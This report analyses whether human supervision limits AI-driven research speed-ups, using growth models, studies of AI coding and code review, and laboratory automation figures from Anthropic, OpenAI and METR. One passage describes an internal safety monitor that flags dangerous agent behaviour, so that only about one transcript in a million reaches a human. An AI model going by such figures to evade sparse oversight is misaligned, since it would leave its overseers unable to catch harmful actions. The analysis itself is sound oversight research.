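So far b has been constant, but more capable AI systems might reduce the human time that each further advance takes. Let C be the capability of the laboratory's systems, and suppose that the hours needed for one more unit of capability fall in proportion to C^θ. A θ of 1 means that doubling capability halves the hours, and a θ of 2 means that it cuts them to a quarter. With upkeep ignored and H fixed,

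dC/dt = (H/b₀) × C^θ

where b₀ is the number of hours that a unit of capability took at the start, when C was 1. The table gives an illustration in which capability initially grows by 0.1 a year.

| θ | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite from year 10 |

If θ is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If θ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If θ is above 1, capability would become infinite at a finite date, which is impossible, so some other input would have to run short first.

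Any of these paths can therefore occur with a fixed supply of supervisors, which is a serious problem for the strong claim that progress can go no faster than supervisors can work. The paths are also hard to tell apart early on, since capability after five years is only 10% higher at a θ of 1 than at a θ of 0. Growth models of AI research contain a similar feedback, and in a note, METR (2026) calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in one such model.

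Accounting for upkeep puts a ceiling on growth. If every unit of capability needs m hours of upkeep a year, growth stops at C = H/m whatever the value of θ, and explosive growth only reaches that ceiling sooner. To remove the ceiling, upkeep per unit has to fall at least as fast as capability rises, so that total upkeep stays within the hours available.

### How well can AI work replace human work?

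Amdahl's law treats human work as irreplaceable by AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, instead measures how easily AI can replace it. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work and σ is 0.25, a laboratory raises its ratio of AI work to human work by only about 2.5%.

Economists often assume that σ stays the same at every level of output. This gives the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula. With AI input A, human effort L and output Y,

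Y = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets how much AI input counts. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI input grows, and output approaches a ceiling set by human effort. With equal weights, and both inputs starting at 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows the factor by which output rises when human effort is fixed.

| σ | With 10 times the AI input | With unlimited AI input |
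|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.14 | 2.96 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no ceiling |

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software development. At that value, doubling AI input raises output by 21%, which is most of the gain that more AI alone could bring. The ceiling on output rises from 16 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.8 to 512 times at 0.9, so when the elasticity is near 1, a modest measurement error could make a tight limit look like one that hardly matters.

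If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is above 1, more AI input can raise output without limit even when the supply of human effort is fixed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares an elasticity of 0.5, where technology and human skill strongly complement each other, with one of 5, where the gains from better technology depend much less on human skill.

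These ceilings assume that human effort on the remaining work stays fixed, but automation frees people to do that work. Once AI input is unlimited, output is proportional to the human effort on whatever AI doesn't do, so moving people there raises the ceiling. Suppose half of a laboratory's staff write code and half do everything else. If AI takes over the coding and all the programmers move to the other work, human effort there doubles, and so does the ceiling, to 2.52-fold at an elasticity of 0.25 and 5.91-fold at 0.61.

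Amdahl's law already accounts for people moving from automated work to the remaining work, because it assumes that time saved on the first goes to the second. With half the work automated, it allows a 2-fold speed-up. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula gives the same result at an elasticity of zero if everyone moves, and no gain if nobody does.

The programmers may not be very good at their new work, at least at first. If they are half as productive as the people already doing it, the ceilings are 1.89-fold and 4.44-fold. The early loss could be especially large if the programmers become supervisors, by the logic of Brooks's law.

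The same shift affects how to read measurements of coding output. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that researchers who produce eight times as much code as before are about 2.83 times as productive overall. This figure varies by no more than 3% for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, people have moved much of their time out of coding, so each remaining hour of coding must yield about 23 times as much code to produce the 8-fold total. But the extra code is also worth less, and the two effects almost cancel. The result does not hold at an elasticity of 0.25, where even unlimited code would make the researchers only 2.52 times as productive.

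Some growth models have no ceiling because they assume an elasticity of exactly 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes one such model and acknowledges that this assumption rules out human bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less value than the last, and growth would trail off. The column argues that automating new tasks fast enough could offset this. In the CES formula, automating new tasks is roughly equivalent to lowering the weight on human effort. At an elasticity of 0.25, cutting that weight from 50% to 10% raises the ceiling from 1.26-fold to 2.15-fold, before anyone changes jobs.

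## Has AI-written code outrun the people who review it?

Software developers with AI tools now produce much more code than they used to, but their output of finished software has grown by less. A shortage of reviewers is one plausible reason. Several large studies from 2026 provide evidence about this, but together they support a narrower conclusion than their headlines suggest.

The studies count work at different stages. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. The developer then submits one or more commits as a pull request for colleagues to review and merge into the project's main code. From time to time the project's developers package that code as a numbered release for users.

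### Does AI speed up coding at all?

The best-known early trial suggested that AI did not make developers faster. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's later results suggest a speedup instead, according to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. METR abandoned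 the design in February 2026.

In May 2026 METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own researchers, who knew best how wrong the developers in the first trial had been about their own speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. The 19% slowdown in that trial is now mostly of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to prefer records of work to people's impressions.

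### How much of the extra code reaches users?

Demirer and colleagues, who produced the elasticity estimate of 0.25, used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users in the same year would have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

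AI coding tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
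| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | counted as zero | 1.3 times |

Adding up the separate effects of all three tools gives 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The total for releases may slightly understate the effect of autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues count that effect as zero because these agents can't publish a release themselves, but the code they write may well make some releases possible. The drop is just as clear for interactive agents alone, from 109% more commits to 20% more releases.

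To test whether developers simply take up new tools when they are about to be busy, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by 23% more commits. Even if the whole Docker increase came from developers who were already about to be busy, most of the agents' effect on commits would remain.

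The release figures are less reliable. They cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted a tool, which for Claude Code was 2,800 of 17,346 users. Releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users and hardly at all for users of two other tools. The data also leave out private projects, and Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, from how much people used the software.

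Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, found a similar pattern among 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Their data came from Jellyfish, which helps companies track engineering work. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that engineers with AI produced 30% more code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in completed software. They could have missed a small increase, since completed features are much rarer than commits and vary more in size.

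### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues treat software production as six layers, in the order of the table above. At each layer, people combine the output of the layer below with effort of their own, according to the CES formula given earlier. Suppose that output from the layer below rises by a factor A while human effort at the current layer stays the same. Output then rises by a factor

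G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ depends on the elasticity σ as before, and θ is the percentage by which a layer's output rises when the output below it rises by 1%. The result, G, becomes A for the next layer.

They fitted the formula to autocomplete alone because it helps only with writing lines of code, so any gain in a higher layer must have come through the layers below it. The best fit has θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines, so the formula gives (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.54 times as many files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 times as many commits, and the same step is repeated for each layer up to releases.

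| Increase with autocomplete | Measured | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. People would still do the same amount of work at the five later layers, and autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain possible from faster typing.

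The fit is good, but much of the evidence for such a low elasticity comes from one step, the drop from 228% more lines to 51% more files. From files onwards, an elasticity of 1 fits almost as well. If each layer passes on 70% of the gain, measured in logarithms, the increases after files are 33%, 22%, 15% and 10%. The low estimate therefore depends heavily on whether 228% more lines meant 228% more work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that agents write wordy code, but argue that this matters less for autocomplete because the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. That is reasonable, though a developer in a hurry may accept a long suggestion where a short one would have done.

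The paper describes its production function as highly stylised and its estimate as suggestive. The estimate also fits the autocomplete of 2022 better than it fits agents. When applied to interactive agents, the fitted formula predicted only about a third of the actual gains in files, commits and pull requests, which the paper attributes to agents also helping with the later layers. An elasticity of 0.25 could still be right for work that people do unaided, but not all the work after the first line of code is unaided today.

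The estimate also does not isolate review. Most of the fading in the GitHub data happens before developers open a pull request, while they are still turning lines into files and commits. The human effort in the formula includes design, coordination and the decision to release. Demirer and colleagues did not measure time spent on review.

### What happened to code review?

Chen and Stratton concluded that review had become the bottleneck. According to TechRadar, the average time to review and merge a pull request in their study rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%.

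Jellyfish gives a more positive account of a preliminary version, saying that code quality did not seem to be suffering and that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. TechRadar, by contrast, reports that AI-written code needed substantially more corrections. Jellyfish helps customers measure the effects of these tools, so it has an interest in good news about them. But its explanations for the missing features are worth taking seriously, and most of them don't involve reviewers.

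Slower review does not necessarily mean less output, because a stable queue delays changes without reducing how many come out each week. In the simple queue described earlier, 23% more arrivals would lengthen the delay by 49% if reviewers went from about 59% busy to 72% busy. Real review is more complicated, and these companies also assigned more people to it. Still, the figures are consistent with reviewers having spare time, so they can't by themselves explain why the amount of completed software did not increase.

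The clearest evidence of overloaded reviewers comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The firm gave the researchers its internal records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

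In early 2025, developers who were active in a given month submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as high. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mostly by asking less of its reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Human reviewers approved around half of pull requests without comment throughout. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and approved twice as many others without comment.

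The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share that received a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with a human comment grew about 1.7-fold. The pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so careful review grew not much faster than the number of people doing it. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and its reviewers had worked at the same rate, volume would have grown roughly 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

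### Did the extra output hold up?

The share of the company's pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers interpret these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become easier, and that none of these measures would detect code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

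The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. It would be expected to shrink if developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to pad the count, which a public target gives them a reason to do. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number and new features to 2.1 times, but without records of reported bugs, nobody can tell whether AI introduced the faults being fixed.

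AI's share of the doubling is harder to determine. The 2.09 figure includes everything that changed at the company over the period. To estimate AI's effect more closely, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, and used other developers in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Their preferred estimate is a factor of 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are more confident that there was a gain than they are about its size.

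The paper describes its results as an upper bound for the industry, and the reasons seem sound. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, and by April 2026 the average developer was using $856 of Claude Code a month, up from $42 nine months earlier. Management was pushing for adoption, and much of the code was new. Adoption raised a developer's output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. A bank with thirty years of accumulated software should expect a gain closer to 12%.

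### Why did this company's output rise?

Output doubled at the company studied by He and colleagues, while two large studies found little or no increase in finished software. Much of the conflict disappears when the studies are compared at the same stage. The company study counted pull requests, which rose in all three studies. In the GitHub data, they rose to 2.5 times their earlier level with all three generations of tools. The company study did not measure releases, completed features or sales, so the company may have doubled its pull requests without its customers noticing much difference.

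The company still differs from the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, where pull requests rose by only 23%, and one difference is how long developers had used AI. At the company, a developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use, so a study of companies that had only recently adopted the tools would miss most of the increase. Stronger models also arrived late in the period, just as everyone was using AI more, so He and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from that of practice.

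The companies also handled review differently. At Jellyfish's customers, reviewers commented more on each pull request and review took longer. The company with the mandate let AI tools do much of the reading and, late in the period, began to approve some changes automatically. Its pull requests still took longer to get through than before, and those it labelled as AI-written spent about 20% longer in human review than others of the same size by the same author. But most of the additional changes no longer had to wait for a person to read them closely.

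This counts against the strong claim that progress can't go faster than supervisors can work. The company had too few reviewers but kept speeding up, because it could decide how much review each change needed. A silent approval preserves a person's authority over the code but gives up most of the quality control. Whether that was a good trade depends on faults that may take years to appear.

### Other explanations for slow releases

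People may not want more software. Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in app marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000. Total use of new products in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were poor or users had no more time to look for them, but more reviewers would not have helped much in either case.

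Some of the extra work may also have been unnecessary. At Anthropic, 27% of AI-assisted work would not have happened without AI, according to a survey that O'Reilly cites. Some of that work was useful, such as prototypes that informed decisions, and some had been left undone before because it wasn't important enough. If a company's engineers spend their spare time on low-priority tasks, the number of commits will rise while the number of features stays flat, even with plenty of reviewers.

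The problems of faulty code and scarce review are harder to separate, because bad submissions take up reviewers' time. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality AI-written contributions, which drain their core developers' time. *The Final Bottleneck* describes how one project, Pi, responded by automatically closing pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the reviewers but also turns away good contributions from strangers.

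Automated tests can hold up code before it reaches a reviewer. CircleCI, a company that runs such tests for other firms, analysed 28 million runs across thousands of teams. The number of runs rose 59%, but the median team's throughput on the main version of its code fell 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Somebody has to repair the failures, so labour may still be scarce, but the people short of time would be the code's authors and the engineers who maintain the tests, rather than its reviewers.

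Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. Many projects publish on a schedule, and a team that releases once a month could triple the work in each release without raising the count. The GitHub developers' releases rose gradually after adoption, so some of the effect may not have appeared by week 30. Jellyfish adds that companies have mostly used AI for lower-risk work, such as fixing old bugs, and that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or on repairing earlier shortcuts. Little of that work would reach customers as new features.

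The best test would be to give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams release more. None of the three studies did this. They inferred the bottleneck from where the gains faded or work piled up. The evidence that a shortage of reviewers is the bottleneck is fairly strong at the company with the mandate, where careful review per person stayed flat while everything around it grew. It is weaker for the GitHub developers, because many of their losses came at stages where nobody else was reviewing.

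### How far do the results apply to AI laboratories?

Like the company that doubled its output, AI laboratories have generous AI budgets and write a lot of new code. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team any more, but that verification, review and security now did. Her team builds a product, however, so its experience is closer to that of a very fast software firm than to that of a research group.

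Weak demand should matter much less in research, because a laboratory is the main user of its own experimental code. A script that helps answer a research question is useful even if nobody releases or downloads it. In much of a laboratory's work, AI's effect may therefore not shrink the way it does between pull requests and releases. For the same reason, the flat use of new apps is weak evidence about whether AI can speed up the search for better training methods.

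Mistakes are likely to matter more in AI research, where a faulty experiment may produce a believable number that other researchers build on before anyone notices. A product company can often release a change, watch what happens and undo it. Cutting back on review, as the company with the mandate did, would therefore be riskier in research. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can relieve slow manual steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Judging whether a surprising result is real depends on both, so an elasticity fitted to autocomplete users in 2022 is a poor guide to how easily AI could take over that work in a laboratory.

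## How much human attention does AI research still need at the leading laboratories?

People at the leading laboratories are still closely involved in most AI research, although agents now write much of the code. At Anthropic, Claude leads about a quarter of the work under human supervision and does none of it entirely alone. Nearly all the evidence is self-reported, and each laboratory measures something different. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that there is no agreed way to measure how much of AI research is automated. A laboratory could truthfully report a huge rise in AI-written code, a modest rise in tasks AI completes without help, and an even smaller rise in the speed of its research.

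### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. This figure, Anthropic's most quoted, doesn't include how long people spent specifying the code, reading it and discarding failed attempts. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for Google, but for new code, which isn't quite the same as merged code. Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen about eightfold, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

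Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring human attention. Anthropic divided its AI research and development into 378 task categories and weighted each by the staff time it takes. It then used Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic calls level 4 "leads".

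The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None had reached level 5, so roughly two-thirds must have been at level 3, where people still direct the work closely. Level 5 would require an AI system to identify a problem and then devise, build, test and deploy a solution, all with nobody involved.

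At level 4, then, a person still decides that a task is worth doing, corrects the agent's course and approves the result. The index does not record how long this takes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people spend 20% of the former time on work that Claude leads (level 4), 60% on collaborative work (level 3) and 100% on the rest. With respective shares of 26%, 64% and 10%, total human time would fall to about 54% of what it was. Removing people from level 4 work entirely would reduce it only to 48%, because collaborative work takes up most of the remaining time. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would save far more human time by moving work from level 3 to level 4 than by removing the last supervisors from level 4.

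Anthropic used its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that rates work from written records may also miss effort that nobody wrote down, such as an afternoon spent fixing an agent's script. The rise is more believable than the exact figure of 26%, because these errors would affect the level of the index more than its trend, unless the raters or the staff's record-keeping habits changed between February and August.

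The index weights each category by the time staff spend on it. If Anthropic updates the weights, a category that agents take over completely will count for less with each update, because staff will spend hardly any time on it. The index could then level off while automation continues.

Anthropic's safety monitoring also shows how little human attention each agent gets. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Supervising them at 12 agents per person, the figure in the earlier fan-out example, would require 2,500 people on duty at all times. The offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Business Today. Since it flags roughly 100,000 a week, the agents must produce something like 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of those reach a person through this channel, or one in a million or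 fewer.

The monitor, however, looks for dangerous behaviour, not weak research. The researchers who asked for the work presumably look at what comes back, but they can't be reading most of what the agents do, so much of their supervision must be checking results and summaries.

### How far do OpenAI's agents get without help?

OpenAI looks at individual tasks that its staff hand to agents. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. People had still intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

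That share allows a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If over half of the successes involved help, agents completed fewer than half of all the tasks on their own. The 50% time horizon for unaided work at OpenAI would then be shorter than this range of tasks. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a rival's model from early 2026, was twelve hours. The comparison assumes that OpenAI's hours, like METR's, are those a skilled person would need, and that the agents would have failed without the help they got.

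In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real research tasks agents can complete without help has stayed near 15 minutes. If he is right, better models have so far let researchers hand over more work, but not leave it unattended for longer.

The researchers' behaviour may partly explain that flat line. When models improve, people give them harder tasks, and a harder task of the same length is more likely to need help. People may also step in earlier than they need to, as the robot operators in Olsen and Wood's experiments did. A researcher who checks on an agent and sees a quicker route has little reason not to step in. OpenAI could measure how much help the agents need by giving them no help on a random sample of tasks and counting how many succeed.

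How often supervisors have to intervene matters more to them than why. An interruption every 15 minutes takes up their attention even if the agent could have managed without help. A laboratory can reduce unnecessary interventions by changing its habits, but necessary ones will persist until the models improve.

### Why METR's trend looks so different

METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the organisation's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year. Tadepalli gives a range of four to seven months per doubling. If the length of the unaided tasks in Naam's analysis had followed the same trend, it would have grown from 15 minutes to four hours in four doublings, or 16 to 28 months.

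The main reason for the difference is probably the tasks. METR gives a model a self-contained problem with a stated goal and a way to score the answer, so somebody has done part of the supervisor's work before the model starts. A researcher with a real problem often has to work out partway through what would count as a good answer. Chan and colleagues add that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and barely test generating research ideas or choosing between them. They also note that benchmarks leave out the practical difficulties of fitting AI into existing work.

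The required success rate matters nearly as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Researchers usually need a success rate above 50% to leave an agent alone, so an agent with a horizon of many hours on METR's headline 50% measure may still interrupt them frequently.

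If the model had made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of task length, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured one was less than a third of that. The model must therefore have failed some fairly short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length, such as a kind of problem it handled badly, so a supervisor can't make an agent dependable just by cutting its work into small pieces.

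METR's measurements have become less certain for the most capable models. It attributed Opus 4.5's upper limit of more than 20 hours to limited test data, and it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The tasks that would distinguish the best models are long, open-ended and the hardest to score without an expert.

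### What happened when the original researchers judged the work?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on something closer to real research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

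The agents could build and run what they needed, so the failures probably lay in research judgement, meaning choosing experiments that would answer the question and deciding what the results supported. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* fits this explanation, as it identifies choosing goals as the main gap in Claude's abilities. The contrast with Anthropic's safety project fits too. Agents there could score their own attempts and did far better than two human researchers, whereas in the two case studies experts checked the work at the end.

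Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors were not neutral judges, since someone who has spent months on a question may reject a reasonable answer that differs from their own. The result may also soon be out of date. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a laboratory's success rate depends on who decides what counts as success, and the case studies are useful mainly because outsiders with detailed knowledge judged success.

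Experts had to read both results to find out that they were unacceptable. A researcher can see at once that an agent has failed to run an experiment, but has to study a completed experiment to tell that it is poor. Better engineering skills can therefore increase the attention each failure takes, at least until the agents' judgement improves to match.

### How much faster does AI make individual researchers?

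Self-reported gains have grown quickly. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that the value of their work had risen 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In an early poll of heavy users, the median answer was 2 times and the average was over 3. In a March 2026 survey of 130 staff, the median answer was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the average answer in informal Slack polls about the best internal model had reached about 12 times by October, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before.

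Earlier evidence gives good reason to doubt employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. A commenter in a LessWrong thread by wunan found even the early figures hard to believe, citing METR's trial in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. The question is also difficult because an employee who says "12 times" has to imagine doing the same job without AI, and much of that job may now be work that nobody would have attempted before.

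Even an accurate answer would not show how much faster the laboratory as a whole progresses. If every researcher runs ten times as many experiments but the extra ones are less promising, progress rises by less than tenfold. The same happens if they all have to wait for the same machines.

### How much faster is the laboratory as a whole?

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace changed over the autumn of 2026. In its public risk report that August, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

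In September Anthropic still found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

On 5 November, METR then published the most detailed outside assessment so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

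METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

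| Estimate | What it covers | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, May 2026 | Value of technical workers' own output | 1.4 to 2 |
| Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | Own output with Mythos Preview | about 4 |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | Own output with the best internal model | about 12 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's overall progress | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's overall progress | 1.7 |
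| Bot Mutiny, on METR's assessment | Benchmark progress, with unreleased models | 1.9 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is twice as fast, that means AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR's central estimate therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic said in September, but the margin is very small given how uncertain both numbers are.

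In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public August report understated the acceleration.

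### How solid is the estimate of two?

The result depends on which models METR includes. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace before or after it. METR also had scores, which outsiders can't check, for unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October. These scores make a change of pace look more likely.

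METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first caveat matters more for human supervision, because agents can correct their own work on such tasks and so need people least. The index's growth rate could double while research judgement improved much more slowly.

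Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

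### How much of the research process has not sped up?

Amdahl's formula can relate the 12-fold individual gains to the roughly twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. If it makes the affected work 12 times as fast, about 52% of the research process must still run at its old speed. If it makes that work only 4 times as fast, the share is about 41%. The result therefore doesn't depend much on whether the staff's March or October estimates of their gains were correct.

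It is much harder to say what makes up the remaining 40 to 50%. If the staff really are 12 times as productive in their whole job, including supervision, most of what has not sped up must be something other than their labour, such as waiting for trial runs to finish. If they were thinking mainly of coding and analysis when they answered, it could be largely choosing problems and deciding what to believe. The polls can't distinguish the two. Records of how researchers divide their time, one of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend, would help.

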